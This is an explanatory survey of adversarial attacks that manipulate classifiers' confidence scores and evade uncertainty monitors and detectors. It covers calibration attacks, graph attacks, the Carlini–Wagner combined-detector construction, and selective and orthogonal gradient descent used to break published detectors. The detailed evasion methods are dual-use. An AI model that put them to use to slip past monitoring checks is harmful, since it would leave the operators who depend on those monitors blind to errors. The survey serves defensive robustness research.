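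Attacking a confidence score directly can do less harm to it than attacking another score, such as softmax. A perfect search aimed at the selector could move its score at least as far as an attack on softmax, since it could choose the same change, so the gap must come from the way ACE searches. ACE takes one step along the gradient, which describes the score accurately only near the starting point. The results at smaller budgets fit this explanation. At ε = 0.0005, the direct attack on SelectiveNet was level with the indirect one for VGG16 and slightly ahead for a version based on ResNet18. The gap also arose because the direct attacks changed the label more often, which forced ACE to shrink their steps. In the test with the variance of MobileNetV2's predictions, the average step was 0.0015 for the direct attack and 0.0019 for the indirect one.

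The result means that keeping the selector secret offers little protection. The softmax probability and the selector depend on the same internal features, so an attacker who has only the classifier can still control the monitor. A tester who attacks only the monitor's own score may also overestimate its safety.

### The need for true labels

Step 2 of ACE uses the true label, which an attacker often doesn't know, to decide whether to lower or raise the confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge this as a weakness for large-scale attacks and suggest that the attacker could use another accurate model's answers instead. Whenever that model makes the same mistake as the classifier, ACE will lower the confidence of a wrong answer, which helps the defender.

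Some attackers don't need to know which predictions are correct. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of someone who wants to bankrupt a lender that approves loans automatically. This attacker raises the model's confidence in every approval and lowers it in every refusal.

The overconfidence and underconfidence attacks that Ledda and colleagues describe are simpler still. They raise or lower every confidence score as far as the budget allows, so they don't need the true label. An overconfidence attack may leave the ranking of inputs unchanged, but it makes a monitor with a fixed threshold accept every input, which raises the monitor's selective risk to the classifier's overall error rate. An underconfidence attack makes the monitor reject every input.

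Ledda and colleagues tested only overconfidence attacks. They ran PGD for 150 steps against Monte Carlo dropout and against ensembles of five networks, on CIFAR-10 with budgets of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Both methods derive uncertainty from disagreement among many predictions. Ledda and colleagues compared two attacks that remove this disagreement while leaving accuracy intact. The minimum-variance attack directly reduces the variance of the predictions. The stabilizing attack pushes all the predictions towards the class that is already most likely. The stabilizing attack was more effective, because variance and entropy both fall when all the predictions give the same class a high probability.

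Ensembles were the weakest method in these tests. At 8/255 the attacks reduced the ensemble's variance to around 10⁻⁶, but only to around 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout, which had started at a similar level. Ensembles resisted ACE better than single networks did, but the two results may not conflict, because Galil and El-Yaniv measured the ranking of answers after one small step, while Ledda and colleagues measured the level of uncertainty after a long search with a budget about six times as large. An ensemble also uses the same five networks every time, so the attacker can compute its gradient exactly, whereas dropout draws new random networks on each run.

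Distance-based uncertainty was easy to attack for a different reason. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) stores a central point for each class in the network's feature space. It assigns an input to the class with the nearest centre and uses the distance to that centre as the uncertainty, so the label and the score come from the same distances. Moving an input towards any centre makes the network more confident. If that centre belongs to a wrong class, the same movement eventually changes the label too, so the two goals of a joint attack on DUQ don't conflict.

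The methods also failed in a task where each pixel gets its own label. Ledda and colleagues attacked a network that outlines objects in photographs, and the minimum-variance attack left high uncertainty along the outlines, where the label has to change abruptly. A second attack removed the uncertainty almost everywhere by pushing every pixel towards the "background" class. This erased the objects from the output, so the attack changed the predictions as well as the confidence score.

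### Raising confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Operators also use confidence scores to catch inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes. A classifier of animals and vehicles has no correct label for a photograph of a house number, so the monitor should reject any label the classifier gives. An attacker who wants the photograph accepted does not need a true label, because any accepted label is a mistake.

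*On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack for this case. At each step, the attack finds the label the network currently prefers and changes the image to make that label more likely. This is effectively PGD, except that it lowers the loss for the network's own answer instead of raising it. Targeting the label the network already prefers keeps the required change small. The label may change along the way, but that doesn't matter to the attacker.

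They trained one set of networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters. They trained another on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The monitor rejected any answer with confidence below 0.9. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images rejected by DUQ and by two methods based on Gaussian processes, DUE and SNGP, which are meant to become less certain as an input moves away from the training data.

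| Method | Letters, no attack | Letters, ε = 0.1 | House numbers, no attack | House numbers, ε = 0.016 | House numbers, ε = 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 100% | 72% | 4% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 95% | 81% | 82% |
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 90% | 2% | 0% |

Changing each pixel value by about four brightness levels cut SNGP's rejection rate on house numbers from 90% to 2%. DUE looks much more robust on house numbers, where its rejection rate stayed at about 80% as the attack budget quadrupled. A robust method could produce that plateau, but so could an attack that follows poor gradients, and DUE failed badly on letters. The house-number result is therefore weak evidence that DUE is safe.

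An ordinary ensemble rejected 53% of the house numbers without an attack and 76% under attack at ε = 0.063, so the attack made it more cautious. Zeng and colleagues used only a single step against ensembles, to match the way they had trained some of them. A single large step can overshoot, which is the problem Galil and El-Yaniv saw with ACE at large budgets. The increase therefore reflects the limits of the attack more than the robustness of the ensemble.

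Longer searches did not have this problem. Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 other classes, and attacked the CIFAR-100 images. As the attack budget grew, dropout and ensembles began to reject the familiar CIFAR-10 images before the unfamiliar CIFAR-100 ones. Using the monitor was then worse than having none, because raising the threshold removed good answers first.

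### Calibration attacks

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers. For example, about 80% of answers given with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose 60 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 54 of them are correct, while 40 answers have a confidence of 0.7 and 20 are correct. The gaps are 0 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

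An attack can ruin calibration without changing the ranking. Halving every confidence score, for example, does this and leaves the AURC unchanged. This matters when a person or another program uses the score itself. *CalCErt* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, points out that a model can remain correct under attack while its confidence becomes badly wrong. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) also found that attacks can seriously harm calibration, and they derived limits on that harm for a given attack budget. Defences against label attacks may not help, since Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) found in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* that some kinds of adversarial training make the ranking of answers worse.

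The most detailed tests on images come from Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*. They compared four attacks, all of which had to preserve the label:

- The underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the probabilities of the top two classes.
- The overconfidence attack pushes the top probability towards 1.
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers the confidence of right answers and raises that of wrong ones. Like ACE, it needs the true labels.
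- The random confidence attack picks a random target for each image and moves the confidence towards it.

In their main tests, the attacker did not use gradients. It repeatedly changed a randomly placed square of the image, queried the classifier, and kept the change only if the score moved in the intended direction and the label stayed the same. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.05. They allowed 1,000 attempts per image, a tenth of the default for the label attack they adapted, because no label had to change. The table shows results on CIFAR-100 for a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy and a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of network, with 93.5% accuracy.

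| Attack | ResNet-50: mean confidence | ResNet-50: ECE | ResNet-50: mean queries | ViT: mean confidence | ViT: ECE | ViT: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | – | 0.882 | 0.064 | – |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 74 | 0.404 | 0.572 | 119 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 16 | 0.974 | 0.043 | 525 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 73 | 0.431 | 0.616 | 105 |
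| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 | 69 | 0.471 | 0.549 | 106 |

The underconfidence attack cut the mean confidence of ResNet-50 roughly in half with fewer than 100 queries per image. The overconfidence attack is more harmful to a monitor than its smaller effect on expected calibration error (ECE) suggests. It even improved the calibration of the ViT, which had been underconfident. But ResNet-50's mean confidence under this attack is 0.996, so nearly every answer passes a threshold of 0.9, including most of the 11.9% that are wrong.

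In theory, maximum miscalibration could raise the ECE further. With accuracy q and K classes, the worst case gives every wrong answer a confidence of 1 and every right answer a confidence of 1/K, the lowest possible for the top class. The ECE is then q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K, or 0.99 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of attempts, but their choice of objective probably contributed too. The attack lowers confidence by reducing the gap between the top two classes, so it can go no further once they tie, even if both still have a probability near 0.5. If every right answer stopped at 0.5 and every wrong one reached 1, the ECE would be 0.56, close to the measured 0.606.

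Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it by the same amount. For images on which ResNet-50 started with a confidence of about 0.9, lowering it by 0.1 took 8.5 queries on average and raising it by 0.1 took 36.5. For the ViT, the averages were 20 and 884. Part of this difference comes from the softmax function, which makes a high confidence harder to raise than to lower. The top class's lead over all the others combined, measured as log(p/(1 − p)) for confidence p, falls by 0.81 when p goes from 0.9 to 0.8 but must rise by 2.40 for p to go from 0.9 to 0.99. Starting from 0.8, where the required changes are closer in size, attacks on ResNet-50 took 6.5 queries to lower confidence and 9.8 to raise it.

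Obadinma and colleagues also tested whether existing detectors of manipulated images could detect these attacks. On CIFAR-100, a detector that looks for unusual internal activations separated ordinary label attacks from clean images with an AUROC of 0.998, but scored 0.902 on the underconfidence version. A detector based on spatial frequencies scored 1.00 on label attacks, 0.705 on the underconfidence version, and 0.523 on the overconfidence version, which is close to guessing. The drop was much smaller in some other tests. On a set of German traffic signs, the frequency detector scored 0.948 against a gradient-based underconfidence attack.

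Keeping the label fixed is harder when the attacker cannot test the attack on the target model. Obadinma and colleagues built gradient-based underconfidence attacks against a ViT, then tested the attacked images on an average of that ViT and a ResNet-50. Mean confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.637, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.048. The ECE is at least the difference between overall accuracy and mean confidence, so accuracy must have fallen below 69%. The attack had therefore changed labels on the combined model as well as lowering confidence.

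### Attacks on graph neural networks

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, such as accounts linked by payments, from their own features and those of their neighbours. An attacker can change a node's confidence score by adding or removing links. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fraudster who links their account to both honest and fraudulent accounts. The system still labels the account as fraudulent, but its confidence drops from 99% to 60%, which may be too low for automatic action.

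Preserving the label is harder when an attack changes a graph's links, because an attacker cannot add half a link the way ACE can halve a step that goes too far. When Dang and colleagues adapted the underconfidence attack from images, a single link was often enough to change the label. Many attempts ended without any usable change, mainly on nodes whose confidence was already near 0.55. The argument that a score-only attack needs a smaller change is weaker here, because even the smallest possible change may be too large to preserve the label.

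Their own method, the Unified Graph Calibration Attack (UGCA), has four parts.

1. It replaces the gap between the top two classes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, a measure of how far the probabilities are from being all equal. With three classes and probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the gap is already zero, but the divergence is log 3 − log 2 = 0.41, so the attack still has something to reduce.
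2. It multiplies the estimated benefit of changing each link by the gap that should remain afterwards. Suppose the top class leads by 0.3. A change that should reduce the lead by 0.2 gets a factor of 0.1. One that should reduce it by 0.4 gets a factor of −0.1, which moves it to the bottom of the list because it would probably change the label.
3. If the label changes anyway, the attack switches to a loss that restores it.
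4. It keeps several altered graphs at every stage and continues from the best of them, a procedure known as beam search. A choice that looks good at first but leads nowhere then does not end the attack.

The attacker in these tests knew the model and could change only links attached to the target node. On 100 nodes, UGCA kept the label every time and lowered confidence by 0.364 on average. A simpler gradient attack succeeded on 76 nodes and lowered confidence by 0.285. Changing links at random also kept the label on all 100 nodes and lowered confidence by 0.237, about two thirds of UGCA's reduction. Much of the weakness therefore comes from these networks' sensitivity to any change in their links, which a fraudster could exploit without knowing the model.

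The effect on calibration depended on how the defender had adjusted the confidence scores beforehand. One method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one constant. On PubMed, a network of medical papers linked by citations, a model calibrated this way had an ECE of 0.074 under the adapted image attack and 0.135 under UGCA. With DCGC, which gives more weight to informative links, the ECE was nearly the same under the two attacks, at 0.062 and 0.065. On Cora, another citation network, the ECE with DCGC was about 0.028 under both attacks, while with a method named GATS it was 0.054 under the adapted image attack and 0.125 under UGCA.

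Dang and colleagues also argue that more accurate models are more vulnerable. This is correct for a perfect underconfidence attack, which lowers every confidence to 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The ECE then equals the accuracy minus 1/K, so it grows with both the accuracy and K.

Their matching claim for overconfidence attacks does not hold under the usual definition of ECE. A model that is always right and always fully confident is perfectly calibrated, but their formula, ((K − 2) × accuracy + 1)/K, gives it an error of (K − 1)/K. The proof counts a correct answer for one class as a calibration error for the other classes. With the usual definition, the ECE after a perfect overconfidence attack equals the model's error rate, so it is lower for more accurate models. This is consistent with their measurements, in which overconfidence attacks on the four citation networks left ECEs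 of 0.018 to 0.088, in several cases lower than before the attack.

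## Attacks that fool the classifier and a detector together

An overconfidence attack can only exploit mistakes that the classifier already makes. A joint attack has no such ceiling, because it creates new ones.

### Softmax confidence as the monitor

The maximum softmax probability is an easy monitor to fool. Confidence rises again as the attack continues past the point where the label flips, so the attacker hardly needs a separate objective for the monitor.

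Carlini and Wagner controlled how far to go with a single number, κ. Their attack looks for the smallest change that gives the input a chosen wrong label t. It minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max of Zᵢ over i ≠ t, minus Zₜ ; −κ ).

The first term is the squared L2 size of the change, and Z stands for the logits of the changed input. The loss ℓ is based on the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, which is positive while the target is behind and negative once it is ahead. The outer maximum keeps ℓ from falling below −κ, so extending the target's lead beyond κ doesn't reduce the loss further. The constant c balances the two terms. The attack finds c by binary search, because the label doesn't change if c is too small and the image changes more than necessary if c is too large.

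For the cat photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1 and the target "dog", the loss starts at 2. With κ = 0, the attack stops as soon as the dog logit equals the cat logit. With κ = 2, it continues until the dog logit is 2 higher, for example at logits of 2, 4 and 1. The confidence in "dog" is then 0.844, the same as the original confidence in "cat".

With K classes, a logit lead of κ over the runner-up guarantees the target class a probability of at least 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^−κ), which is its value when all the other classes tie for second place. To guarantee a confidence of τ, the attacker therefore needs κ = log((K − 1)τ/(1 − τ)). For τ = 0.8, this is 2.08 with three classes, 3.58 with ten and 8.29 with a thousand. If only one other class has a non-negligible probability, 1.39 is enough regardless of K.

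Making the wrong class confident enough to pass the monitor requires a larger change to the image than changing the label alone, but a simple case suggests a limit. Suppose there are two classes and the correct class's logit lead shrinks at a steady rate as the image changes. The monitor accepts the clean image only if this lead is at least the threshold. The attacker has to remove the lead and then give the wrong class a lead equal to the threshold, which takes at most twice the change needed to change the label alone. Raising the threshold above the clean image's lead would make the monitor reject that image too. In real networks the logits don't change at a steady rate, so the ratio can be higher or lower.

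Many attacks that aim only to change the label also produce high confidence in the wrong answer. PGD, for example, keeps raising the loss after the image crosses the decision boundary, until it runs out of steps. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, measured the effect on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a short text description of each class. They ran PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks, for 100 steps on 16 datasets, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. On most of the datasets, all three attacks lowered both the accuracy and the average entropy of the predictions. A monitor based on entropy would therefore tend to rate the attacked images as more reliable than the originals.

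### Adding a class for rejected inputs

A separate detector gives the attacker a second output to control. Carlini and Wagner dealt with this by merging the classifier and the detector into one function, G, which has an extra class for rejected inputs. Let D be the detector's output, positive when it rejects an input and negative when it accepts. The first N entries of G are the classifier's logits, and the last is

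G for "rejected" = (D + 1) × the largest logit.

If the logits are 4, 2 and 1 and D is 0.5, the last entry is 1.5 × 4 = 6, so "rejected" wins. If D is −0.5, the last entry is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so "cat" wins. (This works only if the largest logit is positive, but adding a large enough constant to every logit makes it positive without changing the probabilities.) Whenever G outputs an ordinary class, the classifier has given that label and the detector has accepted it. The attacker can therefore run a standard targeted attack on G.

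The loss ℓ compares the target with its strongest rival, which can now be either another class or "rejected". Suppose the target is "dog", the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for a third class, and D is −0.5. The "rejected" entry is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so cat is the strongest rival and the attack tries to change the label. After some steps, the logits are 2.5, 3.5 and 1, and D is 0.2. The label is now "dog", but the "rejected" entry is 1.2 × 3.5 = 4.2, which is higher than dog's logit, so the attack starts trying to fool the detector.

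Carlini and Wagner built G from logits because probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude during an attack, so no single value of c would work for the whole search. They warn that attacking with the most obvious loss function often makes a defence look much more robust than it is.

### The detectors of 2017

Carlini and Wagner used attacks of this kind on ten detection methods from seven papers. Four of the methods used either a trained network or an estimate of how typical the input is, and the attacks evaded all four. The table shows the average L2 change the attacks needed. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits.

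| Detection method | Dataset | Classifier alone | With detection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with a class for manipulated images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate network that examines the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Separate network that examines hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Density estimation | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |

For the first two methods, the increase on CIFAR-10 was below 5%. For the third, Metzen and colleagues' detector, it was 34%, but people still could not tell the attacked images from the originals. The best version of this detector that Carlini and Wagner managed to train caught only 81% of images from a strong attack that was not designed to fool it, while rejecting 28% of ordinary images. It caught 99% of simpler attacks.

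Density estimation compares an input's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images that have the label the classifier gave the input. If few of them are close, the detector rejects the input. The attack on this detector first ran an ordinary label attack, then adjusted the result until its density was higher than that of half the training images. For speed, the adjustment at first used only 100 randomly chosen training images. The average change was 3.81, large enough that people could begin to notice it, so the detector gave some real protection on digits.

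A density-based detector gave no protection on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner took the closest adversarial example for each test image and found that its density was higher than the original's 80% of the time. So an attack that targeted only the classifier also made most images look more typical to the detector.

Three methods relied on principal component analysis, which re-expresses data as a list of components ordered by how much they vary:

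- Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that manipulated digits put unusual weight on the last components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always 0 in MNIST and which attacks tend to alter. An attacker can simply leave those components unchanged. On CIFAR-10 the difference did not exist.
- Another method let the classifier see only the first components. With 25 of them, a simple network needed nearly three times as large a change as with all 784. But it was still easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network without protection.
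- A third looked at the components of hidden layers in a chain of tests, and accepted an input only if it passed every test. Against a strong attack that ignored the detector, the first test caught 62% of manipulated digits and rejected 37% of ordinary ones. The whole chain would have rejected 92% of ordinary digits and 98% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

One method had the easier task of deciding whether a whole batch of images was manipulated. Its statistical test failed on batches of 100 digits and, on CIFAR-10, even with 10,000 images.

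Another defence blurred each image slightly before classifying it, which removed 80% of the adversarial examples that had only just crossed the decision boundary. An attacker unaware of the blur could overcome it by using a larger κ, but this made the change to the image about three times as large. An attacker who knew about the blur could treat it as one more layer of the network and attack the combination, with an average change no larger than without the defence.

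The tenth method, which measures uncertainty with dropout, held up best.

The attacker didn't always need the detector's parameters. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one copy of Metzen and colleagues' detector on each half, and attacked the first copy. On digits, 84% of the resulting adversarial images also fooled the second copy. A larger κ raised this to 98% but increased the average change to the image by a further 28%.

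### Weighted losses and wasted perturbation

A more common way to attack both models is to add their losses. The attacker minimizes L + λg within the perturbation budget, where L is low when the classifier gives the wrong answer, g is the detector's suspicion score, and λ sets the detector's weight. This is still current practice. *USAD* (2026) tests its detector with an attack that maximizes the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, weighted equally. *GraphRectify* (2026) also uses attacks that target the classifier and detector together.

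Bryniarski and colleagues explain why the sum is harder to optimize than an ordinary label attack. A label attack has one complicated requirement, a wrong label, and one simple one, the budget. PGD optimizes for the wrong label and enforces the budget by projection. A detector adds a second complicated requirement, which projection cannot enforce, so the attacker has to put it into the loss, weighted by λ. The right λ isn't known in advance, and a value that works at the end of the search may not work at the beginning.

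A badly chosen λ leads to what Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste. Suppose the detector flags any input with g above 0. An attack with a large λ might use perturbation to push g down to −3, well past the point where the detector accepts the image, while the classifier still labels the photograph "cat". With a small λ, the classifier labels the image "dog" with very high confidence, but the detector still flags it.

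Kalita and Singh's attack on their consistency score fits this description when stability has its highest weight, because the attack then rarely changed the label. Some of the apparent trade-off between the two goals may therefore come from combining them in a weighted sum. A better test would be an attack that optimized for stability only once the label had changed.

*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) shows how much the choice of attack can matter. The honeypot defence trains a network to misclassify any image that carries a hidden pattern. Attacks that follow the gradient tend to find this deliberate weakness, so the images they produce have internal activations similar to those of images with the pattern. The detector rejects any input whose activations point in nearly the same direction as those of the patterned images.

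The designers reported an AUROC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks and 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attacks, which had 6.3 times the usual budget. Carlini minimized an ordinary weighted sum for 100 steps at the usual budget, and the AUROC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The designers had tried the same formula, and Carlini could not explain why their attempt had failed. His attack was sensitive to the weight λ. A value of 5 was too small and 10 was too large, but 8 worked.

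Carlini then replaced the sum with a rule that switches between the two goals, and the AUROC fell to 0.02. Nearly every attacked image looked less suspicious to the detector than the ordinary ones. At a threshold that rejected 10% of ordinary images, the detector caught none of the attacks.

Hiding the signature did not help either, because ordinary attacks on the network produce images with activations close to it. An attacker can estimate the signature by averaging the activations of many such images. The break took two and a half hours from first opening the code, which Carlini describes as typical of the attacks in Tramèr and colleagues' study of thirteen defences. The honeypot designers responded by adding randomness and using more layers.

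### Selective and orthogonal gradient descent

Bryniarski and colleagues turned Carlini's switching rule into two general attacks. Selective gradient descent checks the label before each step:

1. If the classifier doesn't yet give the target label, take a step that lowers L and ignore the detector.
2. If it does, take a step that lowers g and ignore the classifier.
3. Project the result back into the budget and repeat.

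Taking separate steps for the label and the detector removes the need for λ, and the attack spends no steps on the label while it is already wrong. But a step to fool the detector may change the label back, and a step to change the label may make the detector more likely to flag the input. If the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, each step undoes most of the previous one.

Orthogonal gradient descent deals with this by removing the harmful part of each step. When working on the label, it replaces the gradient ∇L with

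∇L − (∇L · ∇g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g.

The term subtracted is the part of ∇L that lies along ∇g. What remains is perpendicular to ∇g, so a small step along it leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. When working on the detector, the attack swaps the roles of L and g. (The formula printed in the 2021 paper, read literally, subtracts the projection of ∇g onto ∇L. That changes only the length of ∇L, or reverses it, and does not make it perpendicular to ∇g.)

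For example, two gradients of length 1 might have a cosine of −0.762, the median that Yun and colleagues measured for part of their detector. The projection removes the part of ∇L that opposes ∇g and leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.762²) = 0.648. The table shows how much each step changes the two losses, as a multiple of the step size. Negative changes help the attacker.

| Step | Change in L | Change in g |
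|---|---|---|
| Plain step for the label | −1.00 | +0.76 |
| Plain step for the detector | +0.76 | −1.00 |
| Both plain steps | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Projected step for the label | −0.42 | 0 |
| Projected step for the detector | 0 | −0.42 |
| Both projected steps | −0.42 | −0.42 |

Two projected steps make 76% more progress than two plain ones, but they also move the image 76% further in the same overall direction. In this simplified case, projection saves steps but does not reduce the change that the attack needs. Carlini likewise notes that attacks with and without projection are equivalent if the attacker can take enough steps. A strong conflict between gradients can therefore make an attack look weaker than it is if the tester stops too early.

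Designers can also try to control the angle between gradients. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of small networks to have either parallel or perpendicular gradients. They then attacked one network of each pair and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other. The median success rate was about 92% for parallel pairs and about 17% for perpendicular ones. Perpendicular gradients are therefore useful against an attacker who knows only one of the networks. The result is little evidence of protection against a joint attack, because perpendicular gradients don't conflict.

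### Four detectors broken in 2021

Bryniarski and colleagues tested their attacks on four published detectors that no one had yet broken:

- The honeypot detector, in a version that ignores a random selection of neurons when it compares activations.
- Dense layer analysis, in which a second network examines the activations of the classifier's dense layers.
- The sensitivity inconsistency detector, which compares the classifier with a twin that sees a transformed copy of the image. Its designers expected the two to disagree on manipulated images.
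- A detector borrowed from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. It examines how the differences between neighbouring pixels follow one another.

The target for each image was a random wrong label. The table shows success rates at ε = 0.01, which is about 2.5 brightness levels per pixel value. The second column gives the highest rate implied by the designers' own tests. The other columns give the rates when the detector rejected 5% or 50% of ordinary images. The steganalysis test used ImageNet, and the other tests used CIFAR-10.

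| Detector | Designers' tests | Selective, 5% | Orthogonal, 5% | Selective, 50% | Orthogonal, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 93% |
| Dense layer analysis | 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 16.3% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 76.6% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | – | 98.8% | – | 54% |

With the more common budget of 8/255, about three times as large, every attack succeeded on at least 99.6% of images when the detectors rejected 5% of ordinary images. Even when they rejected half, the better attack on each detector succeeded on 62% to 98% of images.

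Neither selective nor orthogonal descent was always better. Selective descent succeeded more than twice as often against dense layer analysis, but orthogonal descent succeeded far more often against the honeypot detector at the stricter threshold. A tester who used only one method would have overestimated at least one defence. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their attack without adapting it to the specific detector.

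Bryniarski and colleagues used the designers' own code or trained models for the first three detectors, and the designers of the first two confirmed that the attacks worked. The steganalysis result is less direct because they rewrote that detector, replaced its final stage with a small neural network, and used a smooth approximation for a rounding step that has no useful gradient. Their result shows that an attack can defeat the pixel statistics, but the original final stage might have behaved differently.

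### A recent detector that compares layers

Yun and colleagues describe a more recent detector, which they tested with several kinds of attack. It relies on the fact that an attack often disturbs a few consecutive layers of a network much more than the rest. Its first part, recovery testing, uses small networks, fitted to ordinary images, to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer, and large errors concentrated in a few layers are suspicious. The second part, logit-layer testing, applies slight, learned transformations to the image and measures how much the output changes relative to the internal features.

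The detector converts both scores to a common scale, centred on 0 for ordinary images, and adds their squares. Squaring makes unusually low scores count as suspicious too, so the detector would catch an attacker who pushed the scores as low as possible, as Carlini did with the honeypot detector.

Detection was nearly perfect against label attacks in most tests. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.9999 for AutoAttack and 0.960 for Square, which uses only queries. On ImageNet, it was 0.9999 for PGD and 0.912 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

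Part of this success may come from the excess confidence that the attacks produce. When Yun and colleagues removed the prediction's entropy from the logit-layer score, the score's AUROC against PGD fell from 0.986 to 0.594, but its AUROC against Square barely changed. PGD tends to push the classifier's confidence far higher than it needs to, which makes the attack easier to detect. An attacker who stopped at an ordinary level of confidence would not produce this signal.

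The two joint attacks were much more successful. One was orthogonal descent, and the other minimized a weighted sum of the classifier's negative loss and the full detector score, for three values of the weight λ. The conversion to a common scale is a staircase function whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so the attack replaced it with a smooth line when computing gradients. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

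| Attack | 5% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the classifier only | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| Orthogonal descent | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.25 | 23.4% | 74.8% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | 22.6% | 73.0% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | 20.7% | 68.5% |

Yun and colleagues calculate the robust accuracy in this table over the images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. The defence fails on an image if the attack changes the label and the detector accepts the result, and it succeeds otherwise. For example, if the classifier is right on 930 of 1,000 test images and the attack fools both the classifier and the detector on 737 of those 930, the robust accuracy is 193/930, or 20.8%. As a share of all 1,000 images, it would be 19.3%.

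Images that the detector would have rejected without any attack also count as successes under this measure, so a detector that rejected everything would score 100%. The 68.5% in the last row comes from a detector that rejects half of all ordinary images. This matters less at 5% false positives, where the joint attack still defeated the system on almost four images in five.

The true figure may be lower still, because each increase in λ made the attack more effective at both thresholds. At 5% false positives, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 8 points at λ = 1), but at 50% the trend is clear, so larger values of λ would have been worth testing. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their detector offers no guarantee and that stronger joint attacks, restarts and query attacks remain to be tried. The 97.6% in the first row doesn't show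 resistance to query attacks in general, because that attack used only the classifier's output and did not try to evade the detector.

#### Why gradient conflict did not protect it

Yun and colleagues examined 1,000 attacked images and found that the gradients for changing the label and for lowering the recovery score pointed in conflicting directions on 99.8% of them. Even so, this conflict didn't stop most joint attacks.

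One reason is that they measured the conflict on 1,000 images from a PGD attack that ignored the detector and had already changed the label. On clean images, the two gradients conflicted only 54.2% of the time, about as often as by chance. An attacker who considers the detector from the first step can take a different route and may never reach the region where the conflict is strong.

The other reason is that the conflict involved only one part of the detector. On the same attacked images, the gradient for lowering the logit-layer score conflicted with the label gradient 40.7% of the time, and the median cosine between the two was slightly positive (0.088).

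Yun and colleagues also attacked each part separately. The table shows robust accuracy at a 50% false positive rate when the attacker directly targeted the score in use.

| Score in use | Orthogonal descent | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery testing only | 56.2% | 75.6% |
| Logit-layer testing only | 55.3% | 46.5% |
| Both | 80.8% | 68.5% |

The combination is much stronger than either part under orthogonal descent, but weaker than recovery testing alone under the weighted sum. A defence is only as good as its result against the best attack, so the lower number in each row is the one to compare. These numbers are 56.2% and 46.5% for the parts and 68.5% for the combination, so combining the parts gives an improvement of about 12 points over the better one.

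Comparisons between detectors also depend on which attack is used. Yun and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 62.6% for dense layer analysis at ε = 0.01, which matches Bryniarski and colleagues' result for orthogonal descent. Selective descent would have left only 17%.

#### Combining the detector with a more robust classifier

Yun and colleagues also paired the detector with an adversarially trained classifier, one whose training included attacked images. This raised robust accuracy under the same weighted-sum attacks to between 93.3% and 93.6% at a 5% false-positive rate.

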